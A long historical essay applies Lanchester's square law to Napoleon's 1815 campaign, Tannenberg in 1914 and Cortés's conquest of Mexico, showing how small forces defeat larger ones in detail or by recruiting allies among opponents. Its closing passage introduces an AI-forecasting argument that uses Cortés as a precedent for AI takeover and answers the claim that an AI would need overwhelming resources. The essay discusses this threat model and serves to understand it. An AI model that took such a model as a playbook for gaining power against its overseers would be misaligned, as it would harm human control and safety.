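Blücher took up a position around the village of Ligny, less than seven miles from Quatre Bras. The French did not attack at either place until the early afternoon. Age of Revolution, a history website, attributes the delay to the men's exhaustion after the previous day's marching and fighting. Ropes adds that Napoleon was waiting for his left wing, where General d'Erlon's corps had fallen far behind. At three that morning, one of d'Erlon's divisions had still not reached the Sambre.

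At Ligny about 63,000 French fought 83,000 Prussians, though Gneisenau told his king that there had been 120,000 French. Napoleon's central position had therefore failed to give him local superiority in the battle where he most needed it. With soldiers of equal quality, the Prussians should have won with 54,000 men left, but the French broke through the Prussian centre in the evening. The French lost between 8,300 and 12,000 men. The Prussians had about 16,000 killed or wounded, and another 8,000 deserted or went missing.

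Taken at face value, these losses imply that each French soldier was 1.75 to 2.5 times as effective as each Prussian, easily enough for Napoleon's plan. But some of that advantage came from the ground, because Blücher's reserves stood in masses on an open slope facing the French guns, a mistake Wellington avoided two days later. A French eyewitness described the Prussians taking every shot without cover.

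At Quatre Bras, Ney began with about 20,000 men against perhaps 8,000, but he attacked cautiously. Wellington's troops kept arriving and numbered between 32,000 and 36,000 by nightfall. Each side lost between 4,000 and 6,000 men, and the allies kept the crossroads. Ney still served as a containing force by preventing Wellington from helping Blücher.

Clausewitz says that Napoleon had sent 48,000 men forward under Ney. Fewer than half of them fought, mainly because d'Erlon's corps of nearly 20,000 was sent back and forth. A staff officer turned it east towards Ligny while it was on its way to Quatre Bras. The French at Ligny took it for an enemy column, and Napoleon held back his main attack while he found out who it was. Ney then ordered the corps back. D'Erlon was within reach of the Prussians by then, but he turned most of his men round and got to Quatre Bras after the fighting had ended.

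D'Erlon's 20,000 men would have given Napoleon about 83,000 at Ligny, as many as Blücher had, and they would have arrived on the Prussian flank. If they had joined Ney instead, he would have had 40,000 men against at most 36,000. The French had interior lines between two battlefields a few hours' march apart, but d'Erlon's corps, a sixth of their army, marched between the two and fought in neither battle.

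### What Wellington promised at Brye

At about one o'clock on the 16th, before the fighting started, Wellington rode over to see Blücher at Brye, just behind the Prussian position. They discussed whether Wellington would send help to Ligny, but none came. Oskar von Lettow-Vorbeck, the official Prussian historian of the campaign, wrote in 1904 that Wellington had broken a promise to help and that this was a major cause of the defeat. Peter Hofschröer has since argued that Wellington knowingly deceived the Prussians to make them stand and fight.

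Wellington had certainly misinformed Blücher by writing that morning that his own divisions were further forward than they were. Ropes thinks Wellington was repeating a mistaken staff paper, and that Blücher had in any case decided to fight before the letter came. Julius von Pflugk-Harttung, who ran the Prussian military archives, compared the accounts of the meeting and found no unconditional promise. A HistoryNet reviewer admires Hofschröer's book but thinks Hofschröer was tempted to "overclaim Wellington's wickedness".

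Wellington most likely promised to come to the Prussians' aid if he was not attacked himself, but Ney attacked him. The offer was realistic. *On Waterloo* cites an estimate by Neil Carey that, without Ney's attack, Wellington could have had at least 20,000 men on the Prussian right by about five o'clock.

### North to Wavre

A horse had fallen on Blücher during the last charges at Ligny, so Gneisenau chose the line of retreat. He sent the army north to Wavre, about fourteen miles away. Battlefield Anomalies' *The Battle of Ligny* notes that the Prussian supply line ran east through Liège. A cautious general would have followed it, as the Austrians and Piedmontese had followed theirs in 1796. On the 17th Wellington also fell back north, to a ridge near Waterloo, nine miles west of Wavre, so despite the Prussian defeat the two armies were still only a day's march apart.

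From Wavre the Prussians could join Wellington or continue north and make their way round to the Rhine, and it isn't clear how firmly Gneisenau had chosen between these. Wellington told Blücher that he would stand at Waterloo if he could count on at least one Prussian corps. Before dawn on the 18th, Wellington received Blücher's reply that Bülow's corps would march at daybreak and another would follow.

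This was risky because Blücher had given up his direct road home and was about to lead most of his army along muddy lanes, across the front of one French force and with another somewhere behind him. If Wellington had retreated that morning, Napoleon might have caught the Prussians strung out on the march.

Blücher had several reasons to go anyway. He hated Napoleon, and he had learned in 1813 and 1814 how much the allies could do when they combined and that he risked defeat when they did not. Bülow's corps was fresh. The alliance also looked fragile. Gneisenau had written on 12 June that if the allies suffered a setback, the King of the Netherlands would immediately try to make peace and ally himself with France. Leaving Wellington to be beaten might therefore soon have given the Prussians another enemy.

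### The army that got away

The French lost most of the day on the 17th. Napoleon spent the morning on a late breakfast and a tour of the battlefield. Around midday he gave Marshal Grouchy about 33,000 men and sent him after the Prussians, then went after Wellington with the rest. The French had not kept contact with the Prussians during the night, and Grouchy set off towards Gembloux, north-east of Ligny, where one Prussian corps had gone. He covered only about six miles in heavy rain before dark.

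Ligny had not improved Napoleon's odds, because Blücher lost 24,000 men there but Bülow then joined him with 31,000. After both battles Napoleon had about 110,000 men, against about 97,000 Prussians and 89,000 under Wellington. To beat them in turn, his soldiers now needed to be about 1.4 times as effective as their opponents, up from 1.15 on the morning of the 16th, when Bülow was still far away.

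Any general who fights an enemy's parts in turn faces this difficulty. The square-law calculation assumes the first part is destroyed before the second fight begins, but most beaten soldiers run away, and many of them come back. To prevent that, he has to pursue them, which uses men and time he needs for the second opponent. If he pursues with his whole army, the second opponent can attack him from behind, but if he turns his whole army on the second opponent, the first recovers. Napoleon tried to do both, and so divided his own army in front of two enemies. In 1796 a government had solved the problem for him by making peace, but in 1814 none did, and Blücher rebuilt his army within weeks.

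Clausewitz thought Napoleon should have gone after Blücher ruthlessly with his main force, whatever Wellington did. He may have been right about the Prussians, who were tired, short of food and close at hand. But Wellington would have had almost 90,000 men and an open road into the French rear. Moran also notes that Clausewitz never explained why a crushing victory over Blücher would have stopped the Austrians and Russians.

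### The hours of 18 June

Wellington had about 68,000 men on the ridge, and Napoleon had about 72,000. Wellington was still worried about his right flank and had left another 17,000 or so men at Hal, eight miles to the west, where they never fired a shot. Clausewitz says Napoleon let his corps leave their camps late so that the soaked ground could dry a little, and then lost several hours forming them up in front of the enemy. The attack began at about 11.30 a.m.

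Bülow had set out at daybreak from Dion-le-Mont, on the far side of Wavre. Blücher sent him first because his corps had not fought at Ligny, but it was the furthest away and had to pass through the town and the other corps. It took about twelve hours to cover a straight-line distance of roughly eleven miles. At about 4.30 p.m. Bülow attacked the French right near the village of Plancenoit. A second corps, under Pirch, came up behind him about two hours later, and the leading troops of a third, under Zieten, reached Wellington's left at about seven.

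Around half past seven Napoleon sent part of the Imperial Guard against Wellington's centre. The attack failed, and the French army fell apart.

Historians disagree about how much Zieten contributed. Some credit his attack with the final collapse, but his leading brigade had only 31 men killed that day, and the cavalry brigade with it had two. He probably helped more by arriving, which let Wellington move his own cavalry from the left to the centre. Bülow had affected the battle much earlier, by forcing Napoleon to send about 14,000 men to hold him off, including the Young Guard and most of the French reserve corps.

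Napoleon had sent Grouchy to contain the Prussians. Grouchy heard the guns at around midday. Ropes worked out that he was then at Walhain, about twelve miles from the battlefield. General Gérard urged him to march towards the sound, but Grouchy refused and went on to Wavre, where he caught up with the Prussian rearguard at four o'clock. Blücher had left only one corps there, under Thielmann, whose chief of staff was Clausewitz. It kept Grouchy busy until the next morning, by which time Napoleon's army had been routed.

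| Date | Fight | French | Allies | French to allied ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Quatre Bras | 20,000 to 21,000 | 32,000 to 36,000 by evening | 0.6 to 0.7 | Drawn |
| 16 June | Ligny | 63,000 | 83,000 | 0.8 | French won |
| 18 June | Waterloo, before 4.30 p.m. | 72,000 | 68,000 | 1.1 | Undecided |
| 18 June | Waterloo, by evening | 72,000 | 118,000 | 0.6 | Allies won |
| 18–19 June | Wavre | 32,000 to 33,000 | 17,000 to 24,000 | 1.3 to 1.9 | French won, too late |

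The allies had needed about 43 hours to combine, counting from the end of the fighting at Ligny to Bülow's attack.

### The square law at Waterloo

The next table applies the square law to Waterloo alone, with 50,000 Prussians.

| French opponents | Result at equal effectiveness | Advantage the French needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wellington alone | French win, about 24,000 left | None |
| Wellington alone, after 14,000 French leave to face Bülow | Wellington wins, about 35,000 left | 1.37 |
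| Wellington, then the Prussians | Prussians win, about 44,000 left | 1.37 |
| Both from the start | Allies win, about 93,000 left | 2.69 |

At equal effectiveness, the formula for a late arrival sets no deadline for the Prussians, because their 50,000 fresh men would have beaten the 24,000 French who would have survived a complete victory over Wellington. The second row shows that losing those 14,000 men turned a slight French superiority over Wellington into a clear inferiority, though it exaggerates the effect by treating them as absent from the start.

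If Grouchy's 33,000 men had been at Waterloo, the French would have had 105,000 against Wellington's 68,000 and could have expected to win with about 80,000 left. Blücher could then have brought Thielmann's corps too, but he would probably have arrived after Wellington was beaten.

These figures are rough. Neither army at Waterloo fought to the last man, and both were packed into a front of about three miles, where many of the men could not fire. Wellington sheltered much of his infantry behind the crest of the ridge and put garrisons in the farms in front of it. The French fought him for five hours before the Prussians arrived, with slightly more men and, by most accounts, better troops, but did not break his army. Their advantage in effectiveness was evidently much smaller there than at Ligny.

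### Who lost the campaign

In his memoirs, Napoleon blamed his subordinates. Ropes agrees with much of this and suspects that Davout, the marshal Napoleon left to hold Paris, would have prevented the disaster in either Ney's place or Grouchy's. Ney wasted the morning of the 16th. He left two divisions several miles behind the front, did nothing about d'Erlon until late in the morning, and then kept back half his force against orders. But Napoleon had picked him at the last minute, and Ney's worst fault, the recall of d'Erlon, followed from an order that reached d'Erlon before Ney knew of it.

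Poor staff work helps explain that muddle. Soult, the new chief of staff, had never done the job for Napoleon, and an order to another corps had already gone astray on the first day. But bad staff work alone doesn't explain why the French lost, because the allies' was not much better. Bülow missed Ligny, Wellington did not know where his own divisions were, and the Prussian march on the 18th began with the most distant corps.

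Grouchy's refusal to march to the guns is the most famous mistake of the campaign, but probably not the most important. He would have reached the battlefield at about six if he had marched at two miles an hour, and after midnight at Bülow's pace. He also had to cross a river, with Prussian troops near enough to block him. He might have delayed Pirch or Zieten, but Bülow was already ahead of him. Grouchy did more harm by starting late that morning and following the Prussians when he needed to get between them and Wellington. Napoleon shared the blame, because he had sent Grouchy off half a day late without knowing where the Prussians had gone.

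The effect of the late start on the 18th is harder to judge. Three more hours might have broken Wellington, who was in serious trouble by early evening even with Prussian help. But by late morning Bülow's leading troops were only about four miles from Plancenoit, waiting for the rest of the column. They would probably have attacked sooner if the battle had begun sooner.

The evidence best supports an explanation that starts on the night of the 16th. Napoleon had too few men to safely leave a beaten army of almost 100,000 unwatched, but he did not watch it for half a day. Even that would have mattered little if the Prussians had retreated towards Liège, as he seems to have assumed they would. He lost because they went north, and because Wellington and Blücher each took a serious risk by trusting the other's promise. The allies were far from fully united. Müffling, the Prussian liaison officer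 with Wellington, had advised Gneisenau in May to avoid uniting completely with the English army, "except for battles". Uniting for battle was enough to defeat Napoleon.

Napoleon left the army for Paris, hoping to find political support for raising another. He abdicated for the second time on 22 June, and Blücher and Wellington entered the city together on 7 July.

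## Tannenberg, 1914: railways and intercepted radio

When the First World War began, Germany lay between France and Russia and planned to use its central position. Under the Schlieffen Plan, most of the army was to beat France while Russia was still mobilising, and then go east by train. Only the Eighth Army, with barely a tenth of Germany's battalions, stayed to hold East Prussia.

Russia had promised France an early attack and moved sooner than the Germans expected. Paul von Rennenkampf's First Army crossed East Prussia's eastern border on 17 August 1914, and Alexander Samsonov's Second Army crossed the southern border a few days later. The Masurian Lakes lay between them. Yakov Zhilinsky, who commanded both armies, wanted Rennenkampf to keep the Germans from retreating to Königsberg while Samsonov cut them off from the river Vistula.

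The table's last column shows how much more effective each German unit had to be to beat the two armies in turn under the square law. The author calculated the battalion totals, the ratios and the last column.

| Count | First Army | Second Army | Eighth Army | Russian to German ratio | Advantage the Germans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, with reserves | 222,053 | 280,902 | 209,522 | 2.40 | 2.92 |
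| Infantry battalions | 104 | 176 | 174 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Guns | 472 | 724 | 774 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

All three ratios are above the √2 threshold. The first row probably overstates the Russian advantage in August, because seven more reserve divisions joined Rennenkampf later.

The Germans had just fought Rennenkampf alone, with poor results. On 20 August they attacked him at Gumbinnen with 74,400 men against his 63,800, but broke off the battle after Russian artillery put one German corps to flight. They lost about 14,600 men and the Russians about 18,800. Under the square law, these figures imply that each German soldier was only about 5 per cent more effective than each Russian.

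### By rail and on foot

That evening the German commander, Maximilian von Prittwitz, told his superiors he would retreat to West Prussia. By the next morning his staff had realised that Samsonov was closer to the Vistula crossings than they were, so they would have to stop him first. They ordered most of the army to turn south-west. The movement was already under way when Paul von Hindenburg, a retired general, and his chief of staff, Erich Ludendorff, took over on 23 August.

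Hermann von François's I Corps went by rail because it was closest to the railway. It travelled more than 93 miles, with a train leaving every half hour, day and night. The men unloaded each train in 25 minutes instead of the usual hour or two. The XVII Corps and the I Reserve Corps walked, and on the 23rd they were still about three days' march from Samsonov. A single cavalry division, some older garrison troops and a little infantry stayed to face Rennenkampf's whole army.

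The trains saved I Corps less time than one might expect. The corps could have walked the distance in about six days at 15 miles a day, the average pace of Samsonov's men. On the 25th, after several days of rail movement, François was still complaining that part of his corps and its artillery had not arrived. But the Russians could not move by rail inside East Prussia because their trains ran on a different gauge, as Kibak (2020) points out in *The Battle of Tannenberg*. They had to cart everything forward from the border.

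### The ring closes

Hindenburg's fourth corps, the XX, was already facing Samsonov and gave ground slowly while the others gathered on either side of it. Samsonov followed it north-west. Zhilinsky wanted him to go north, so they compromised by sending the Russian VI Corps north alone, about two and a half days' march from the rest.

On 26 August the two German corps that had come on foot attacked the Russian VI Corps and drove it back. On the 27th François broke through at Usdau, at the other end of Samsonov's line, and forced the Russian I Corps southward. Samsonov's centre kept attacking between them and inflicted heavy losses on a German division on the 28th, but by then both its flanks were exposed. On the 29th François's patrols met those of the XVII Corps, completing the encirclement. Samsonov killed himself in the woods that night or the next.

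Nagornaja (2017), in *Tannenberg, Battle of*, puts Russian losses at about 120,000 men, 95,000 of them prisoners. *The Tannenberg Myth in History and Literature, 1914-1945* gives about 50,000 Russian casualties and another 90,000 prisoners, against German losses of about 10,000. Nobody properly recorded the Russian dead and wounded. Most counts of German losses fall between 10,000 and 14,000, but some reach 30,000.

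### What each side knew

The Germans learned the Russian plan from an order they found on a dead officer on 20 August. Their airmen had also seen Samsonov's columns crossing the border, and refugees reported that Rennenkampf was advancing slowly.

On the morning of the 25th, German radio stations intercepted two unencrypted Russian messages. One showed that Rennenkampf's southern wing would get no further than the town of Gerdauen by the 26th. The other, from Samsonov, gave the day's destinations for his corps. ASA Review (1952), the journal of the US Army's codebreaking agency, printed a translated German account of the messages.

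The second instalment of that account, ASA Review's *The War in the Ether* (1952), attributes the Russians' risk-taking to a shortage of telephone cable and to orders that often reached a corps at ten in the morning of the day it was supposed to carry them out. Samsonov's XIII Corps also had no cipher key, so it could not read coded messages. Military History Matters' *The Battle of Tannenberg* adds that the Germans sent many uncoded messages too, and that both sides knew few would be overheard. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art and science of intelligence in war* likewise describes plain speech as a gamble that the enemy would react too late. That gamble was reasonable for an order that expired by nightfall, but not for one that showed where a whole army was going.

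The Russians knew much less. Rennenkampf had lost contact with the Germans after Gumbinnen and wrongly reported that they were hurrying back to the Vistula, and later that two of their corps had taken shelter in Königsberg. Samsonov's airmen spotted François's corps arriving, but he had too few aircraft and too little good cavalry to find out what was gathering on his flanks. During the battle he lost control of all but the two corps nearest him. On the 27th he watched the fighting from a rise some distance from his radio, and reports from the flanks did not reach him.

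### How much the intercepts mattered

The German official history says the critical decisions came before the messages of 25 August and that the battle would have ended the same way without them. ASA Review replies that no general has ever credited his victory to his intelligence service. Hindenburg's memoirs do not mention the intercepts, and Ludendorff's mention only one, although the Germans picked up dozens. Flicke, in *The Early Development of Communications Intelligence*, also calls the messages decisive.

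ASA Review and Flicke share several passages almost word for word, so they are not independent sources. Flicke had worked in German radio interception, but historians on an official commission into West German intelligence considered him very unreliable. He writes that the head of the radio station at Thorn began listening on his own initiative and sent the results to Hindenburg by motorcycle. The Germans were evidently better organised than this suggests, because Ludwig Deubner, a classics professor who translated for the station at Königsberg, noted in his diary on 21 August that a translator would now be on duty there permanently.

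The official history is right about the plan. By ASA Review's own account, Hindenburg had essentially settled it by the evening of the 23rd, when François's men were already on their trains. The intercepts mattered more to how boldly the Germans carried it out. On the 25th Hindenburg decided he could move even more troops from Rennenkampf's front. At 8 a.m. on the 28th, the Germans learned that the Russian XIII Corps was marching from Allenstein to help the centre and would be near Hohenstein by noon. They sent an aeroplane with orders for the I Reserve Corps to head there by the shortest route, and the XIII Corps was encircled.

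Intercepts also helped steady the German staff. On the 28th an airman reported that Rennenkampf was moving towards their rear. Ludendorff wanted to break off the attack, but Hindenburg overruled him, and later intercepts showed that Rennenkampf was still heading for Königsberg. But intercepts sometimes misled the Germans. On the 27th, news of Russian reinforcements helped persuade François to turn south instead of pressing east to Neidenburg, the route he later took to close the ring.

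The Germans would probably have beaten Samsonov even without the intercepted radio messages. But they might not have captured most of three corps, because that required keeping nearly all their troops in the south for five days with Rennenkampf's army behind them.

### Why Rennenkampf did not come

Rennenkampf stopped after Gumbinnen to bring up supplies. His army was short of ammunition carts and field bakeries and had many horses, each needing about ten times the supplies of a man. When he moved again, he went west, as Zhilinsky had ordered. This would have made sense if the Germans had been retreating to Königsberg and the Vistula, as both men believed.

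Zhilinsky did not order Rennenkampf to help Samsonov until the morning of 28 August. Rennenkampf's southern wing was due on the 26th at Gerdauen, about 50 miles from Allenstein. At Samsonov's pace, that was a march of three to four days, which is a fair estimate of the time the two armies needed to combine. Infantry setting out on the 28th would have arrived after the German encirclement had closed. To arrive in time, they had to start by about the 25th, before the main German attack began.

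Rennenkampf might still have helped without arriving. He had more than five cavalry divisions against the Germans' one, and the mere report that he was coming had made Ludendorff want to call off the attack. A determined advance on the 26th or 27th might have frightened the Germans into turning round.

A popular story blames Rennenkampf's absence on a feud with Samsonov. Max Hoffmann, a German staff officer, had been an observer in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. On the evening of 26 August 1914, he reassured his colleagues that the two generals had quarrelled during that war and would not help each other. In later versions, they punch each other on a railway platform. Advance's *Tannenberg 1914* accepts that they may have disliked each other, but blames the delay on Rennenkampf's orders, tired troops, bad communications and a misreading of German intentions.

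Rennenkampf's movements can be explained by his orders, without a personal feud with Samsonov. He went west when Zhilinsky told him to. After the order of the 28th, the Germans intercepted part of a message, apparently from Rennenkampf, about reinforcements and a cavalry advance to help the Second Army. Further messages then recalled his troops. Samsonov had also helped to separate the armies by persuading Zhilinsky to let him advance further west than planned. Nagornaja describes how Russians later turned Rennenkampf's absence into a story of treachery, which fitted a wider belief in a German conspiracy.

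### More than the square law can explain

The Germans did not clearly outnumber the army they destroyed. They had about 150,000 men in the battle, and estimates of Samsonov's force run from 123,000 to 180,000. *Battle of Tannenberg (1914)* (Paul, 2023) gives 160,000 Germans and 200,000 Russians. These figures put the ratio of Germans to Russians between 0.8 and 1.2. The Germans had superior numbers at particular points, most clearly on 26 August, when two German corps attacked one Russian corps.

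Even with the troop count most favourable to the Germans, the square law predicts that they would have lost about 64,000 men fighting Samsonov's army to the finish. The highest estimate of their actual losses is less than half that. Better soldiers can't explain the gap, because much the same German troops had failed against Rennenkampf a week earlier.

The Germans had more artillery, with 728 guns to 612, and Samsonov was short of heavy guns. His men had also marched for days in the heat and outrun their supplies. But encirclement probably mattered most, because it let the Germans capture beaten troops who might otherwise have escaped. Between 64 and 79 per cent of the Russians lost were prisoners. A surrounded force cannot retreat or bring up food and ammunition, so it may surrender long before the enemy could have destroyed it in combat.

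Encirclement also guarded against the return of a beaten army, which ruined Napoleon in 1815 when the Prussians came back two days after he defeated them. Hindenburg wrote that defeating Samsonov was not enough: "We had to annihilate him." Only then could the Germans safely turn on Rennenkampf. They did not quite annihilate Samsonov's army. Two of its corps escaped, and by one count it still had about 117,000 men and 435 guns.

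### The Masurian Lakes

Hindenburg turned against Rennenkampf's First Army in early September. Reinforcements of 46,866 men from the Western Front had brought his force to about 244,000, against some 306,000 in the First Army. A new Russian army, the Tenth, was assembling to the south with nearly 250,000 more.

This time the Germans used the radio to deceive. On 7 September their station at Königsberg sent a plain-language message about troops joining the northern end of the German line. It mentioned a corps that was really in France, and the sender garbled part of the text on purpose. According to ASA Review, the Russians believed the message and kept their reserves in the north while the Germans attacked in the south.

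The Germans pushed Rennenkampf's army out of East Prussia, but it survived because he retreated before they could get behind him. Estimates of his losses range from about 60,000 to 125,000 men, including 30,000 to 50,000 prisoners. Most counts put German losses at 10,000 to 14,000, though one estimate is 40,000.

### Germany's larger central position

By 28 September the Russian First and Tenth Armies had about 526,000 men facing some 130,000 Germans in East Prussia, a ratio of four to one. Germany had sent much of the Eighth Army south to help Austria-Hungary after its heavy defeat in Galicia. Nagornaja notes that Tannenberg did not end the Russian occupation of East Prussia, and that the Russians returned briefly that winter.

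The advantage in information did not last either. In November the Germans tried to encircle another Russian army near Łódź. By Flicke's account, the Russians had captured a German cipher key, discovered that the enemy was reading their messages, and changed their own cipher. Fresh Russian troops then surrounded the encircling Germans, who broke out only after German and Austrian codebreakers solved the new cipher and found a weak sector held by cavalry.

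In the west, Germany needed to beat France quickly but failed. According to Flicke, the Germans there were as careless with radio as the Russians had been at Tannenberg. The French picked up about 350 messages from one cavalry corps in two weeks, which revealed a gap between two German armies near the river Marne. French and British troops advanced into it in early September, and the Germans, without the men who had gone to East Prussia, had to retreat. Russia's early invasion had therefore taken some pressure off France, although Samsonov lost his army.

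The allies could not join their armies across Germany, but they could attack from both sides. In September 1914 Britain, France and Russia agreed not to make peace separately, a pledge similar to the one Napoleon's enemies had made at Chaumont. Railways let Germany move a corps between fronts far faster than its enemies could, but its enemies could use the railways behind their own lines to replace a beaten army. Russia left the war in March 1918, three and a half years after Tannenberg. By then the United States had entered it, and Germany lost in the west that autumn.

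Germany did better at first in the Second World War. It beat Poland in 1939 and France in 1940, while a pact kept the Soviet Union from fighting it. Then in 1941 it invaded the Soviet Union with Britain still undefeated, and in December it declared war on the United States. The Soviet Union lost armies in encirclements much larger than Tannenberg, but replaced them. Germany could still move divisions between fronts, but by 1944 it had too few for any front.

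## Mexico, 1519–1521: a small force that gained allies among its opponents

Hernán Cortés's army in Mexico grew during his campaign. Napoleon and Hindenburg, by contrast, lost men in every battle, even the ones they won, and their enemies could usually raise more. Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 Spaniards. Two years later he besieged the Aztec capital with somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 people, nearly all of them from the region and many of them former opponents or subjects of his opponents.

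### An empire of separate cities

Three cities, Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tlacopan, had dominated central Mexico together since 1428. Tenochtitlan, the strongest, stood on islands in a lake, held 150,000 to 200,000 people, and depended on the mainland for much of its food and drinking water. Gardiner explains in *The Aztec Empire* that conquered cities kept their own rulers and customs, paid tribute, and obeyed because they feared Aztec armies. Running the empire this way took few resources but gave the subject cities little reason to be loyal, and Gardiner thinks defection was the empire's greatest danger.

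Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces, lay about 60 miles east of Tenochtitlan. The Aztecs had attacked it repeatedly, most recently in 1517, but had never conquered it.

### Tlaxcala fights, then changes sides

Cortés reached Tlaxcala in September 1519 with about 300 Spaniards and some allies from the coast. The historian Ross Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, reconstructs what followed. About 3,000 Tlaxcalans ambushed the Spaniards, and more attacks came over the next days, including one at night by 10,000 men. Spanish guns, crossbows and especially horsemen broke up the Tlaxcalan formations, but more than 45 Spaniards died and nearly all the rest were wounded. Cortés was left with about 250 Spaniards, ten injured horses, fewer than a hundred native warriors and dwindling supplies. He could not safely retreat, because his coastal allies might have turned on him if he looked weak.

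In the night attack, the Tlaxcalans outnumbered Cortés's force by at least 25 to 1. To match them under the square law, each of his men would have had to be more than 600 times as effective as a Tlaxcalan. Under the linear law, each would have had to be only 25 times as effective. The linear law probably fits better, since most of the attackers could not get close enough to strike. Even so, Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans were winning and that Cortés would eventually have lost.

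The Tlaxcalan rulers stopped the war. Their general, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to continue, but his losses were high, and his main political rival, Maxixcatl, argued for peace. The rulers ordered Xicotencatl four times to stop. He gave way only when the troops of Maxixcatl's province and of a neighbouring city went home. Hassig suggests that the rulers had also seen how useful even a few Spaniards could be. A Mesoamerican army usually won by breaking the enemy's formation, which was very hard when both sides had the same weapons. Spanish weapons could open a gap, and Tlaxcala had enough men to exploit it.

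Much of this is inference, because the only eyewitness accounts are Spanish and most were written years later. But the Tlaxcalans had good reason to want a new ally, since the Aztecs had nearly surrounded them.

The allies marched first to Cholula, a city that had switched its alliance from Tlaxcala to the Aztecs a year or two before. The Spaniards massacred its nobles and installed a new ruler. Cortés's men said they were preventing an ambush, but Hassig finds no good evidence of one. He thinks the Tlaxcalans steered Cortés there to regain Cholula as an ally and to test the Spaniards.

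### Into Tenochtitlan and out again

The Aztec ruler Montezuma let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan on 8 November 1519. In the traditional account, Cortés soon took him prisoner and ruled the empire through him for months. The historian Matthew Restall disputes this in *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. According to a 2018 review in The New York Review of Books, Restall thinks Montezuma governed as usual until shortly before the fighting began, and that the Spaniards were the ones under guard. The reviewer finds parts of this convincing but objects that Restall ignores testimony from several Spanish soldiers, some of it hostile to Cortés, that Montezuma had accepted the king of Spain as his overlord.

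Cortés had sailed without permission, and in the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés left a garrison in Tenochtitlan, surprised Narváez near the coast and took the defeated men into his own army. While he was away, one of his officers massacred Aztec nobles and the city revolted. Cortés returned, but the Aztecs besieged him in his quarters, and on the night of 30 June the Spaniards fought their way out. By the time they reached Tlaxcala, Cortés had lost about 1,000 Tlaxcalans and more than 865 Spaniards, which was more Spaniards than he had landed with.

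Xicotencatl argued for dropping the alliance. Some later accounts say the Aztecs had offered to share their empire with Tlaxcala, though Cortés never mentions this. Tlaxcalan troops later marched to the Valley of Mexico in three days, so Tlaxcala and Tenochtitlan were close enough to combine against the Spaniards within a week. Their long hostility prevented it. Tlaxcala's rulers chose to stay with Cortés and asked for more in return, demanding control of Cholula and two other cities after the war.

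### The siege

Narváez's expedition had brought smallpox. By autumn the disease was killing people throughout central Mexico, including Montezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, and in December it killed Maxixcatl, Cortés's main supporter in Tlaxcala.

At the end of December 1520 Cortés marched back into the Valley of Mexico. A faction in Texcoco, led by Ixtlilxóchitl, joined him against its king, who stayed with the Aztecs in Tenochtitlan. The faction's support gave Cortés a base in the core of the empire. He spent the next months attacking or winning over the cities around the lake, which cut Tenochtitlan off from its remaining allies.

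*Cortes Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon* (Fitch, 2004) reprints the letter in which Cortés counted his Spaniards on 28 April 1521. He had 86 horsemen, 118 archers and musketeers, and a little over 700 other infantry. He had also built 13 small warships to control the lake. Tlaxcalans cut the timber, and more than 8,000 people from the Texcoco region worked every day for 50 days on a canal to launch the ships. One of the Tlaxcalan armies that came for the siege reportedly had 60,000 men.

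Nobody knows how many fought on each side. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), a post by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gives 80,000 to 200,000 native allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. On those figures, the Aztecs could have outnumbered Cortés's allies by nearly four to one or been outnumbered by 2.5 to one. Restall thinks that the besiegers outnumbered the defenders five to one and that only one besieger in 200 was Spanish.

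Cortés's allies joined or left him depending on how the war was going. During the siege, the people of Xochimilco, another city on the lake, joined him. In a letter reprinted in Fitch's *Cortes Wins New Indian Allies* (2004), he wrote that they begged him to forgive their slowness. On 30 June 1521 the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards in one battle, and many of Cortés's allies then left. The Aztecs understood that his support depended on his success, and in the American Historical Association's *Mexicas Sacrifice Spaniards*, Cortés describes them sending messengers to the provinces with two severed horses' heads to prove that the Spaniards were losing.

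Enough allies returned for the siege to continue, and on 13 August Tlaxcalan warriors captured the last Aztec emperor, Cuauhtémoc, as he tried to escape. Cortés wrote that near the end of the siege he could not stop his allies from killing more than 15,000 people in a single day. He had reasons to blame others, but he could hardly have fully controlled an army with so few Spaniards in it.

### How recruiting changes the arithmetic

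A general who defeats an enemy in detail has fewer soldiers after each fight, so he must finish before he runs out, unless he can recruit more. Suppose 100 Blues meet one group of 60 Reds after another, all equally effective. The table applies the square law to three cases. In the first, each Red group fights to the last. In the other two, each group gives up after losing 20, and the remaining 40 either go home or join Blue. These figures are the author's own.

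| Fights so far | Blue's numbers if Reds fight to the last | If survivors go home | If survivors join Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 89 | 129 |
| 2 | 53 | 77 | 161 |
| 3 | Blue loses | 63 | 195 |
| 4 | – | 45 | 230 |

In the last column, Blue more than doubles in size while fighting 240 Reds, and each fight is easier than the one before. Not all the survivors have to join. Blue loses about 11 men in the first fight, so 11 recruits out of 40 are enough to keep it at its original size.

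Recruiting from inside a hostile coalition works even faster, because each defector both weakens the enemy and strengthens the recruiter. If 100 Blues face 200 united Reds and 50 Reds change sides, each side has 150. When the Texcoco faction joined Cortés, the Aztecs lost its soldiers and also had to fight them.

But an army that grows this way can also shrink quickly. After four fights, only about 78 of the 230 soldiers in the last column are original Blues. If one defeat sends the recruits home, a united force of 100 could beat the Blues who remain. Cortés came close to this after the battle of 30 June 1521.

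Tlaxcala joined Cortés while it was beating him, and kept the alliance after his worst defeat. It had its own war with the Aztecs, and its decisions depended more on that war than on his record in battle. The table, which suggests that a force gains allies by winning, therefore fits only some of what happened in Mexico.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo wrote his post to answer a common argument that no single actor can take over the world unless it has more power than everyone else combined. On this view, an AI would have to start with the resources of a great state or grow far faster than the rest of the world. He calls one version "The China Argument": China is far more capable than any one person and still cannot take over the world, so an AI would need to be vastly more capable than a person to do so.

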